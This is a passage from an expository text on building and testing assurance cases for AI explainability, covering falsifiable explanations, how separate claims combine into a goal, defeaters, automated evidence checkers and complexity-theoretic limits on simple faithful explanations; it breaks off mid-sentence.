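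Even a perfect sample can't make up for a badly chosen claim. A surrogate that never flags anyone disagrees with the hospital's network on only 3% of patients, so the claim of agreement would be true even though the surrogate is worthless. Separately testing 59 patients the network flagged and 59 it didn't would expose the problem. Agreement also doesn't establish faithfulness, since the bank's surrogate reproduced decisions for the wrong reason. Tests of faithfulness need other measures, which a later section covers.

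### Claims about process and claims about results

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, gives an example of a claim that justifies a choice of model. The team states that it "compared the decision tree classifier with less interpretable models" and found no improvement in accuracy that would justify losing interpretability. This statement combines several claims. Project records can show that the team made the comparison. Test results can show whether the other models were more accurate, but those results depend on how much effort the team put into tuning them. Whether an improvement would have been worth the loss of interpretability is a judgement, and an auditor can assess it only if the team says how large an improvement would have led it to choose another model.

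According to Leslie and colleagues, a property claim typically needs evidence "that the relevant action was performed". This is the right evidence for a claim about process, but their example shows how little it can establish. A developer cites a report as evidence that stakeholders approved a design. The developer had posted the plans to them, allowed a week for objections and counted silence as approval. This establishes that the consultation took place, but not whether the stakeholders approved.

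The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases* has a similar gap. It supports the claim that a system is "sufficiently robust" with the argument that developers trained it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, and evidence that this training took place. Such training often helps, but only a later test on altered inputs would show whether it helped enough.

Claims about process are still worth making. Some results, such as a rare fatal misunderstanding, are too infrequent to measure before deployment, and evidence of careful work is then much better than nothing. Process claims can also be refuted, since an auditor may find no record of the claimed work in the project's files. But it is a mistake to treat them as claims about results, because "We consulted nurses while writing the guide" could be true even if no nurse can find anything in the guide.

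### A criterion for inherent explainability

The hospital's limit on questions and endpoints works only for trees. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test for any kind of model. Their complaint is that people call certain models inherently explainable by intuition, which an auditor has no way to check. The test has five steps:

1. State who the explanation is for, what language it uses and what purpose it serves.
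2. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are inputs, calculations and outputs, and the arrows carry data between them.
3. Divide the graph into parts, and attach to each part a hypothesis about what it does and evidence that the hypothesis is true.
4. Do the same wherever parts join. If one part calculates a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure, the reader still needs to know whether the model adds them or multiplies them.
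5. Check the coverage. Every node must belong to an explained part, every join must have its own explanation, and the explanations must build up to one that runs from the model's inputs to its outputs.

The evidence can be mathematical or experimental. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a model creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and the formula for that part is b(age − 50)² + c, with b positive. The slope is 2b(age − 50), which is negative below 50, zero at 50 and positive above 50, so the hypothesis must be true. If the formula is too complicated to analyse this way, a researcher can remove the part and see what changes, or feed in many inputs and record the outputs. Merry and colleagues accept such experiments but point out that they show only that the hypothesis is consistent with the cases observed, and the same is true of the 59 agreements.

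Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to several models. A linear regression with five inputs passes easily, because each input has a coefficient and the contributions add up. A regression with 10,000 inputs also satisfies the formal conditions, since "all 10,000 features combine additively" is true. But a reader learns almost nothing from that statement, so they conclude that it would probably fail their earlier requirement that an audience can understand and use the explanation. Grouping the inputs into meaningful clusters might help, if such clusters exist. A decision tree passes because each path is a rule and exactly one path applies to any patient.

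Their example of a failure is a small dense neural network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 336 connections and 2^336 possible subsets of them, or about 10^101. They argue that nobody could search so many for meaningful parts. But a large number of subsets doesn't by itself make a model hard to divide. A linear regression with 336 inputs has just as many, yet anyone can divide it up by looking at one input at a time. The dense network is hard to divide because nothing in its structure suggests where one part ends and another begins. This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it does not prove that no useful division exists.

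The most substantial test is on PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. Merry and colleagues wrote an explanation for each predictor, four more for clinically meaningful groups of predictors, and one for the whole model. For age, for example, the hypothesis is that each additional year raises risk by about 7–8%, and the evidence is the model's coefficient. They drafted the explanations with generative AI and checked them by hand against the original publications.

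Merry and colleagues intended this explanation for academics who work with predictive models, so it does not support a claim that GPs or patients can understand PREDICT. They also suggest that readers who accept the case study are themselves verifying it, but this is weak evidence because a reader can accept an explanation without being able to use it. They acknowledge that their framework does not evaluate whether an explanation is good or useful. It also does not evaluate whether the model is right about the world, so a model that is wrong can still pass.

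For an assurance case, the main difficulty is that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary. A model that passes is inherently explainable, but a team's failure to find a suitable explanation does not refute the claim that a model is explainable, because such an explanation may still exist or the model may be explainable in some other way. A team can avoid this problem by making its claim about one particular explanation: "This set of annotations covers the whole model, and every annotation is true." A single counterexample can refute that claim. For example, if the hospital's explanation includes the rule that the model flags everyone who takes more than 25 breaths a minute and has falling blood pressure, finding one such patient whom the model did not flag is enough.

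### Explanations as falsifiable hypotheses

Merry and colleagues test hypotheses about the model. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, go further and test a hypothesis about the physical sample that the data came from. They define an explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis that connects some readable output of the model to that sample. Under this definition, a heat map becomes an explanation only when somebody states what its bright areas correspond to in the sample, and a further experiment could refute that statement.

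Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a neural network on infrared microscope images of bowel tissue, with labels indicating only whether each image came from a cancer sample. The network first produces an activation map, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and then classifies the image from the map alone. The researchers hypothesised that high activation marks tumour and the tissue associated with it. Infrared imaging leaves the tissue unaltered, so they could stain the same sections with the dyes that pathologists normally use. A pathologist outlined the tumour regions on the stained sections, and the researchers compared the outlines with the map.

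The Dice score measures this overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Across 25 slides the average was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The active area consistently lay inside the pathologist's outline, so a score of 0.63 means it covered only about 46% of the outlined region. The network therefore rarely marked healthy tissue, but it left more than half of the tumour-related tissue unmarked. It still classified whole slides with 99.1% accuracy, so a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of an explanation.

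Schuhmacher and colleagues describe the result as "good agreement", the same phrase they had used in an earlier preprint for scores above 0.5 on three tissue sections. The phrase does not specify what score would have counted as bad agreement, so the experiment has a clear object and measure but no clear threshold for refuting the hypothesis. As a more demanding test, the preprint suggests cutting out the highly active areas with a laser and sequencing their DNA, which should contain more tumour mutations than DNA from inactive areas. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (2024) applies the framework to another family of methods, which learn from labels on whole slides and infer which small patches contain tumour.

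Mosig, one of the pathology researchers, later wrote a philosophical defence of the approach with Florian Boge, *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025). They argue that explanations drawn from AI can contribute to scientific understanding, but only when researchers make them testable. They first use the history of scurvy to show why understanding matters. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed that lemons cured scurvy, but for more than a century afterwards the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Sailors had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic cure. People who know that a treatment works, but not why, may unknowingly change it in ways that stop it working, and a wrong explanation can lead them to the wrong treatment.

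Plausible accounts are also easy to invent. Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations of AI to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where an ingenious author can find a use for any trait and no trait counts against the theory. They consider a hypothesis testable only if researchers would reject it in some definable circumstances and it is precise enough for them to specify those circumstances.

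They do not ask for a single decisive refutation, partly because the cut-off for one is usually arbitrary. They prefer to compare rival explanations and let confidence in each rise or fall. The most useful evidence is something that one explanation predicts and its rival rules out. To measure this they use a formula for explanatory power, where H is the hypothesis and E the new evidence:

(P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E))

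Explanatory power runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the hospital's team thinks the network flagged a patient because of low blood pressure. The patient was also on a ward where most people are very ill, so the network might have used the ward instead. The team considers the two explanations equally likely. It then changes the ward in a copy of the record and leaves the blood pressure alone. If the flag has a 95% chance of staying under the first explanation and a 5% chance under the second, then P(H | E) is 0.95 and P(H | not E) is 0.05. The explanatory power is 0.9, so the experiment is well worth doing. Asking a doctor whether low blood pressure is a sensible reason would hardly separate the two explanations.

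Boge and Mosig's preferred real example comes from drug research. Scientists trained models to recognise compounds that act on two biological targets, and feature attributions highlighted a caffeine structure in some of these compounds, suggesting that this structure causes the double effect. A literature search then turned up an independent study of a different class of caffeine-based compounds that acted on both targets. The study does support the hypothesis, but the search was not a very risky test, because finding nothing would hardly have refuted it. Boge and Mosig suggest a stronger test, comparing a varied group of chemicals that contain caffeine with a control group that does not.

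They are more reserved about the tumour study, because it explains the network's output but adds nothing to the understanding of cancer. This matters less to an assurance team, which usually has to explain the network's behaviour. Like the scientists, the team can still test an explanation on something other than the data that suggested it, and name a rival explanation before the test.

### Objections to the approach

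A failed test may mean that the measure was wrong and the claim was right. Schuhmacher and colleagues say, and may be right, that their maps differed from the pathologist's outlines partly because the stained slides had poor image quality, which made the outlines harder to draw. Ozturk and Aydiner had a worse problem. They compared two sizes of a language model, which scored 8.0% and 8.8%, but later found that their scoring program had accepted false matches. They could not rescore the answers because they no longer had the originals.

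The objection is sound, but it is a reason to test the measure first, because a team that blames the measure only after bad results is protecting its claim from refutation. The hospital could try its forward simulation on a few people who built the model and certainly understand it. If they fail too, the questions are bad. The hospital should also keep the raw answers. If a measure turns out to be faulty, the claim is untested again. Ozturk and Aydiner handled this properly by reporting that they could not establish any reliable effect of size.

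Another complaint, which is correct, is that "sufficient" expresses a value judgement that no measurement can settle. The threshold of 27 nurses out of 30 still depends on that judgement but states it as a number. A patients' representative can now object that the hospital is prepared to let one nurse in ten misread the model, which was impossible when the claim was only that training is "sufficient". Leslie and colleagues similarly describe justification as relational, meaning that regulators and other stakeholders have to examine the case and may dispute it. The danger is that a number looks more objective than it is. It helps to report how many nurses passed as well as whether the threshold was met, since 26 passes and 5 passes are both failures but call for very different responses.

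The most worrying objection is that teams may choose claims because they are easy to pass. Fixing the threshold in advance only partly solves this, because a team can choose an easy threshold, but it does prevent some tricks. Ozturk and Aydiner had registered a minimum score of 0.65 for a measure meant to distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. The measure scored 0.008, where 0.5 is chance, so it had ranked the examples almost perfectly backwards. Without a registered criterion, someone could have reversed the measure afterwards and announced a score of 0.992. Ozturk and Aydiner, who both belong to the organisation that develops the system, reported the failure.

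People outside the team need some control over the test, to guard against claims that are too easy to meet. Once the guide is finished, nurses or a regulator could choose which limit the documentation task covers, so that the developers can't make that answer especially prominent in the guide. The team can also run each test on something that should fail it. If nurses who never took the course do as well on the forward simulation as those who did, the scores are no evidence that the training works.

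## How separate claims support the overall goal

A hospital could pass every test in the previous section and still have a weak assurance case, because the tests support property claims one at a time and the team still has to argue that the claims together establish the goal. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guidance, property claims establish a goal "collectively", and Burr and Leslie write that they "jointly satisfy" it. Neither phrase specifies how one false claim would affect the goal.

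### All, any or some

Claims can support a goal in several ways:

- **All of them are needed.** A nurse can't explain a flag correctly if the reasons on her screen are false, or if she misreads them. The case needs both faithfulness and understanding.
- **Any one of them would do.** A team can use a model that people can follow directly, or an opaque model with faithful post hoc explanations. It doesn't need both.
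- **Each adds some weight.** Good interviews, good quiz scores and a fall in unnecessary calls to doctors would each make it more likely that nurses understand the flags, although none would settle it.

Most explainability cases mix claims that are all needed with claims that can make up for one another, and don't mark which are which. The Alan Turing Institute's introductory example rests on claims about user training, an intrinsically interpretable model and accessible documentation, but its diagram doesn't show whether all three are needed. If the team replaced its decision tree with a neural network, the claim about the model would become false. The case would then fail if all three claims were needed. If good training can make up for an opaque model, the case might survive, but the training would have to teach people to use post hoc explanations, and the example has no claim that such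 explanations are faithful.

A team could remove the ambiguity with one sentence stating, for example, that the goal requires an interpretable model *or* faithful post hoc explanations, *and* a course *or* a manual that teaches professionals to use them. A reviewer would then know which failures would leave the goal unmet.

Alternatives make a case stronger only if they tend to fail separately. If a course and a manual each have a 90% chance of teaching nurses what they need, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99%. But if one person wrote both, a misunderstanding of the model would probably make both fail, so the chance stays close to 90%.

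Evidence for a claim also adds more weight when it comes from independent sources. Suppose a reviewer is at first undecided about whether nurses understand the flags, and each of three findings is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. If the findings are independent, the odds that nurses understand the flags rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three come from the same six enthusiastic nurses, the odds could stay near 3 to 1, or 75%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, similarly allow two sources to raise confidence in a claim if they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms.

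### What the arithmetic guarantees

When the overall goal requires every claim to be true, the doubts about each claim add up. If three such claims each have a 95% chance of being true, each is false in five of 100 equally likely outcomes. At most 15 outcomes therefore contain a false claim, and all three claims are true in at least 85. These limits hold even if the claims depend on one another, because any overlap between the failures only reduces the number of outcomes with a false claim.

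The step from the claims to the goal can also be wrong, since the claims may all be true and still leave out something important. If the step has a 90% chance of being sound, it fails in 10 of the 100 outcomes, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 75%.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all three claims hold | Chance that the claims and the step hold |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide (the guaranteed minimum) | 85% | 75% |
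| They are independent | 85.7% | 77.2% |
| They coincide as much as possible | 95% | 90% |

A goal can be true even if the argument for it fails, so 75% is a lower bound on the probability that the goal is true, not an estimate of it.

Barrett and colleagues call this calculation the sum of doubts. It comes from Assurance 2.0, a strict method for building assurance cases that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the calculation's assumptions, but the minimum holds without it, and only the alternative of multiplying the probabilities requires it. This is an advantage because claims about one project are seldom independent. As they point out, the same team and budget may be responsible for several of them.

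Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for updating the safety case and one for switching off. The argument had seven parts, including the assumptions behind each step. They gave the parts illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90%, which multiplied to about 17%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so adding them could not guarantee any minimum confidence in the overall claim. To reach 95% overall by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part, which they think would be extremely difficult.

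Both methods also seem to give more thorough cases lower figures, because every new claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising the figure by hand for a more rigorous case, which Barrett and colleagues consider ad hoc and subjective. A better remedy is to reassess the step from the claims to the goal whenever the list of claims changes, so that a shorter case loses confidence for what it leaves out. Suppose a case with three 95% claims omits faithfulness. A careful reviewer might give the step only a 50% chance of being sound, which makes the guaranteed minimum 35%. Adding a faithfulness claim with a 90% chance of being true adds 10 points of doubt, but if the step is now 90% likely to be sound, the minimum rises to 65%.

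### Why separate pass rates can hide a joint failure

A team can be certain that each of its claims is true and still miss the goal if the claims are about pass rates. Suppose that the hospital's explanations are faithful for 90% of flags and that nurses understand 90% of them. Here are two ways that 100 flags could produce those rates:

| | Failures on different flags | Failures on the same flags |
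|---|---|---|
| Faithful and understood | 80 | 90 |
| Faithful but misunderstood | 10 | 0 |
| Understood but unfaithful | 10 | 0 |
| Unfaithful and misunderstood | 0 | 10 |

If the goal is that nurses get a true reason they understand for at least 85 of every 100 flags, the hospital meets it in one column and misses it in the other. Repeating the separate tests with more flags would not show which column describes the hospital.

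The worse column is quite plausible. A model's behaviour may be simple for some patients and complicated for others. Where it is complicated, an explanation is likely to lack either the detail or the clarity it needs. Researchers have proved that simplicity and faithfulness can conflict in this way. Each further requirement also lowers the minimum. If explanations must also arrive on time, and 90% do, as few as 70 flags in 100 may meet all three requirements. With five requirements at 90% each, the minimum is 50.

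Testing faithfulness and understanding on the same flags would show how often both hold, but it wouldn't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. A case therefore needs at least one end-to-end test, which measures the goal itself. The hospital could draw flags at random from the operational distribution and alter copies of the records to find out which of several changes would cancel each flag. Nurses would then see the flags and their explanations during ordinary shifts and choose the change they think would cancel each one. Because some nurses could guess correctly from medical knowledge, a comparison group should see the flags without the explanations. The explanations can improve the nurses' choices only if they reflect the model, arrive in time and make sense to the nurses. If the explanations don't help, the separate tests can show where the problem is.

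Testing can't replace the rest of the argument when failures must be extremely rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of commercial aircraft, whose critical systems may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, the same failure-free test supports a prediction about ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that machine learning may not get this benefit, because the prior confidence comes from understanding how the system works.

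Few explainability goals need one-in-a-billion reliability. A ward can directly measure whether nurses misread one flag in ten or one in fifty. The hospital has to rely mainly on argument only for very rare misunderstandings, such as one that kills a patient.

### Questions that expose gaps

Burr and Leslie borrow three tests from the law of evidence. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim, and material if it could affect the outcome, which rules out proving facts that nobody disputes. It is admissible if no rule excludes it, as courts exclude hearsay. They then ask reviewers to consider three things:

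1. the probative value of each item, meaning how much it does to establish a particular claim
2. whether the evidence for each claim is sufficient, singly or together
3. whether the whole case is sufficient for the goal.

In the Turing Institute's example, details of a training course are relevant to the claim about training but do little to prove it. Adding test scores might make the evidence sufficient for that claim. The case as a whole would still be insufficient, because well-trained people can't accurately explain an output if the explanations they rely on are false. A reviewer who checks each claim separately could easily miss this.

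Burr and Leslie offer no general rule for when a case is sufficient, because they think it depends partly on whether its recipients accept the evidence as a reason. One of their examples shows how a gap can arise. A team claims that independent experts assessed its data to minimise bias. This claim may be necessary for a goal about health equity, but it can't support the goal alone. In another example, a single impact assessment supports two claims. This saves work, but if the assessment is flawed, both claims lose their support, so a reviewer should not treat them as independent.

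Looking for defeaters is a more active way to find gaps. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the hospital claims its nurses understand the flags because they did well on a test. Someone could doubt the claim because agency nurses never took the course, or doubt the evidence because some nurses had seen the questions beforehand. They could also doubt the step, because nurses who can predict a flag may still be unable to explain it to a family. This last objection is probably the easiest to overlook, because it can apply even when the test results are genuine.

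Barrett and colleagues explain that in Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects without support, along with every claim above it, up to the goal. The team can refute the defeater with evidence, or change the system or the argument to address it. If some doubt remains, the team has to assess the risk and accept it openly. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for finding defeaters includes circular reasoning and words that change meaning between claims. The meaning of "explainable" could easily change if the goal is about patients but the claims below it are about doctors.

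They also suggest prioritizing doubts by how likely each is to be right, how much effort it would take to resolve, and how much the goal depends on it. In their cyberattack example, refuting a doubt about detection would raise the product figure from 17% to 25%, while refuting one about switching the system off would raise it only to 20%. Other things being equal, the developer should investigate the doubt about detection first.

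Counting resolved defeaters is a poor measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the Baconian probability, a score that records the number of resolved defeaters beside the total. A team that finds ten defeaters and resolves nine scores 9|10, which seems worse than the 2|2 scored by a team that barely looks, finds two and resolves both. The score also doesn't specify how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater.

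### Stating the rule of inference

Many assurance cases connect claims with arrows and leave the reader to work out why one supports another. Assurance 2.0 requires a reason for each connection. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list its five kinds of argument step. A step can also have a side claim, which justifies the reasoning. The examples in this table are invented:

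| Step | What it does | Example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes an abstract claim specific | "Explainable to nurses" becomes "nurses can identify what would cancel a flag" | This is the kind of explanation the ward needs |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about the network becomes a claim about its surrogate | The surrogate depends on the same inputs in the same way |
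| Decomposition | Divides a claim into simpler ones | The goal becomes faithfulness, understanding and timing | These three are enough |
| Calculation | Supports a claim with a calculation | Two pass rates of 90% give a joint rate of at least 80% | Both rates describe the same population of flags |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim | Test scores support the claim about understanding | The test resembled ordinary shifts |

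As Barrett and colleagues explain, the claims and the side claim must together *entail* the claim above, so that it can't be false if they are all true. This settles the ambiguity in the Turing Institute's example, because every claim under a decomposition is needed. A team that wants to allow alternatives can write one claim with an "or" in it. The side claim that "these three are enough" gives critics a definite statement to challenge. But the rule only makes the gap visible, and somebody still has to judge whether the three claims are enough.

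Chen and colleagues try to make that judgement more systematic with a standard way of dividing up a case. They split a vehicle's development into requirements, testing and use after deployment, and divide these phases into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, they make claims about the people, machines, methods, materials and environment involved, and pair each with a measurement claim about its evidence, so a full case has at least 150 parts.

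The researchers applied the framework to AV2.0, a self-driving system from the British company Wayve, in which one neural network does all the driving. They published three of the 15 worksheets, which cover the materials for setting requirements, the people who do the testing and the methods for monitoring cars on the road. The case study shows that a team can fill in the template for parts of a real system and trace each claim to a proposed document. It did not test whether the framework finds gaps that other methods miss, because nobody built a second case for comparison or looked for hazards the template had overlooked.

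The worksheets also show that a template can be completely filled in without the claims being right. The row about running tests contains the claim about setting up the test environment, apparently copied from the row above. Much of the evidence is also about process. For example, the team would support the claim that testers are suitable by supplying the testers' CVs and a report that checks their qualifications. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative criteria are not enough for complex evidence.

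The size of the case also makes it harder to be confident in the overall goal. If all 150 parts are necessary and each has a 99% chance of being true, the doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum probability that every part is true is zero. If the parts are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 22%. At 99.9% each, the guaranteed minimum is 85%. Dividing a goal more finely helps people find omissions, but it doesn't increase confidence unless the smaller claims are much easier to support.

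### Automating the step from evidence to claim

Software changes faster than people can rewrite a long case, so some researchers want programs to combine the evidence. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), proposes the Composable Assurance Framework. It stores each test result as an assertion, which is a machine-readable record of the property, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions. A cryptographic fingerprint ties the record to the exact model or dataset that the developers tested. Three rules then combine the assertions:

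- **Propagation** updates an assertion when something changes. Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The weighted average gives the new collection an accuracy of 0.92.
- **Aggregation** combines components. If two models score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness, a rule that takes the minimum gives the pair 0.6. Another option is a weighted average.
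- **Dependency** makes one assertion rely on others. The chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its data are accurate and it usually retrieves the right documents.

The propagation example is sound as long as the accuracy figures are right and the two sets of documents don't overlap. The aggregation rule is riskier. Zhao calls taking the minimum score conservative, but if each score is a pass rate and the pair fails whenever either model fails, the pair's true pass rate could be as low as 0.4. The same rule would give the hospital's explanations a joint pass rate of 90%, when the true rate could be 80%. Averaging the scores could be even worse, because excellent documentation could offset unfaithful explanations.

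The dependency rule has a logical gap because Zhao's formula makes accurate data and good retrieval necessary for truthfulness, but the program treats them as sufficient. A chatbot can retrieve the right document and still misreport it. Zhao's illustrative case study includes an end-to-end check on the deployed chatbot. Automated fact-checking of its live answers finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, above the permitted 3%, and the system restores an earlier version.

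Zhao's case study follows one chatbot through an illustrative scenario, so it shows how the rules work but not whether they make systems safer. For properties that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes a signed expert review that the program can't override. Explainability would often need such a review, or a study with users, because no record of the model can show that a patient understood an explanation.

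A program can also treat evidence as sufficient just because it exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures this error with 64 artificial records of decisions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Each record had to show details such as who acted, on whose authority and on what basis. Solozobov left eight records intact and damaged the other 56 in seven ways, for instance by removing the policy behind a decision or introducing conflicting identities. A checker makes the error, called overclaiming, when it labels a record sufficient although a required property is missing or unclear.

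| Checker | Cases called sufficient | Overclaims, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace of the decision? | 56 | 75% |
| Does the record have a valid format? | 56 | 75% |
| Is there a ledger entry? | 40 | 50% |
| Are all four standard types of document present? | 8 | 0% |
| Does the record pass the validator for its type? | 8 | 0% |
| Does each required property have evidence? | 8 | 0% |

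When Solozobov removed the policy, all three simple checks approved all eight affected records. The same error would occur in an explainability case if a program marked "explanations provided" as established because it found a log file of explanations.

The percentages depend heavily on the design. Since seven-eighths of the records were insufficient, a checker that approved everything would overclaim on 87.5% of them. Solozobov notes that a checker that rejected everything would score a perfect 0%. The three stricter checkers did better than rejecting everything because they also approved all eight sufficient records. But the last checker, which examines each property separately, was right about only 56% of the individual properties, so it could reach the right verdict on a record without reliably locating the fault. Fixed rules generated the damage and the correct answers, so the results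 show that checking for presence can fail badly, but not how often this happens in real organisations.

### Objections to assurance cases

Teams that write a case for their own system have a motive to look for support and overlook trouble. Barrett and colleagues describe a team that wants to show its AI lacks a dangerous ability, so it chooses an unusually difficult test. The system's failure then looks reassuring. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that users of Assurance 2.0 counter confirmation bias by actively searching for defeaters, including by building counter-cases. This helps only if the people searching want to find them. A biased team can list weak objections and refute them all, which is a good reason to bring in outside reviewers to find flaws, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

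A case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. Burr and Leslie quote the official review, which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers and that preparing it had become a "tick-box" exercise. Chen and colleagues report a related criticism, that teams sometimes write cases to document decisions they have already made.

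Burr and Leslie reply that the Nimrod failure came partly from the organisation's culture, and that a visible argument at least lets outsiders challenge it. Both points are reasonable, but they limit what a case can prove. If a case's value depends on an honest culture, readers need evidence of that culture from outside the case. Visibility helps only if someone with enough time and knowledge reads the argument, which is less likely when it has 150 parts.

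A result of 85% looks precise, but the 95% confidence figures behind it may be guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, which collects forecasts from a panel of experts, with language models as the experts. They argue that this makes the estimates more reproducible and potentially more transparent, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with absolute figures and would use them mainly for less critical systems. Figures are easier to defend when a team uses them to decide which doubt to investigate next, provided that reasonable changes to the guesses don't alter the ranking of the doubts.

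There is no conclusive evidence that assurance cases improve safety. Burr and Leslie give two reasons for this, citing the safety researchers Sujan and Habli. Industries mostly use safety cases where disasters are severe but rare, so there are too few events to compare. Practice also varies so much between industries that it is hard to isolate the effect of a safety case. The feedback survey from the Turing Institute's workshops was favourable, but it recorded opinions about the method and did not test it.

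Explainability should be easier to study than air crashes, because misunderstandings are common enough to count. Researchers could plant known faults in descriptions of several systems, such as an unfaithful explanation or a test that used the wrong patients. For each description, half of the reviewers would read an assurance case and the other half an ordinary report with the same evidence. If the reviewers who read assurance cases found more faults without raising more false alarms, that would be direct evidence that the format improves judgement.

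## What mathematical proofs say about simple and faithful explanations

Some explainability claims can be proved false without testing, because no explanation could make them true. Such a proof can cover even explanation methods that nobody has invented yet. But it holds only under its own definitions, which in this field are often narrower than the terms suggest.

### Explanations as short programs

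*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. A model's complexity can be far below its file size, since a short program might reproduce the full behavior of a network with a billion weights.

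Under Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, an explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant gives a different output from the model for at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

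This theorem follows almost directly from the definition of "shortest". It doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation and the model disagree on, by how much, or whether anyone will ever encounter those inputs. Rao's general error bound adds little, since it guarantees only that the worst error is at least the smallest gap between the model's output and any other possible output. For a yes-or-no model, that means the explanation is wrong about at least one input, which the theorem already shows. For a risk score that can take any value, the smallest gap is zero, so the bound rules nothing out.

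A counting argument shows that very few possible models have short explanations. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and a model can output yes or no for each, so there are 2^1024 possible models. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of at most 100 bits, so fewer than one model in 10^277 has an exact explanation that short. Even if explanations of this length may be wrong about a tenth of the combinations, they cover fewer than one model in 10^133.

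Rao uses the same kind of counting for functions chosen at random. Rao's theorem is that, for a function with n yes-or-no inputs, almost certainly every explanation of up to nearly 2^n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. But the proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, and the theorem is false for much longer explanations. For example, a program that stores 60% of the answers and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong on at most 20% of combinations. The argument is sound for 100-bit explanations of ten-input functions, where the chance that any explanation is right on at least three-quarters of combinations is below one in 10^25.

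Trained models are not random functions, however. "Flag anyone with at least six of these ten signs" is one of the 2^1024 models, and it fits in a sentence. A team can't rely on calculating its own model's complexity, because no program can do that in general. Finding a short program for the model shows that its complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is high.

Rao also concludes that the size of explanations of smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao's construction divides the input space into a grid and records one value per cell. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 cells and ten inputs need 10 billion. This shows that such a grid is enough, but it doesn't show that one is necessary, and a linear formula with ten inputs needs only 11 numbers. Rao's matching lower bound can't be right as stated, because it also covers constant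 functions, which a single number explains perfectly.

### The impossibility theorem for regulators

According to Rao's Regulatory Impossibility Theorem, no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an article in a newsletter on AI assurance, summarises this as a choice of any two of the three.

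The proof starts from a limit on how much complexity people can follow. If a framework permits models of any complexity, some will exceed that limit, and the gap theorem guarantees that simple explanations of them contain errors. Rao then says that the error stops being negligible as the models become more complex, but this doesn't follow, because the error bound doesn't grow with complexity. A model could output 0.3 plus or minus a billionth, with a coin toss fixing the sign for each input. With enough inputs, such a model can be arbitrarily complex, yet the explanation "always about 0.3" is never off by more than a billionth.

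A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that a framework that permits every possible model can't guarantee a simple and accurate explanation for each one, because no short explanation can approximate some of them. This doesn't establish whether a particular powerful model has such an explanation. Legal transparency duties conflict with the theorem only if they require explanations that imitate every permitted model almost perfectly.

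Rao's proof also treats capability as if it were complexity. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, make the connection properly, by bringing in the task. Apart from some small terms, and on average over inputs, they prove that:

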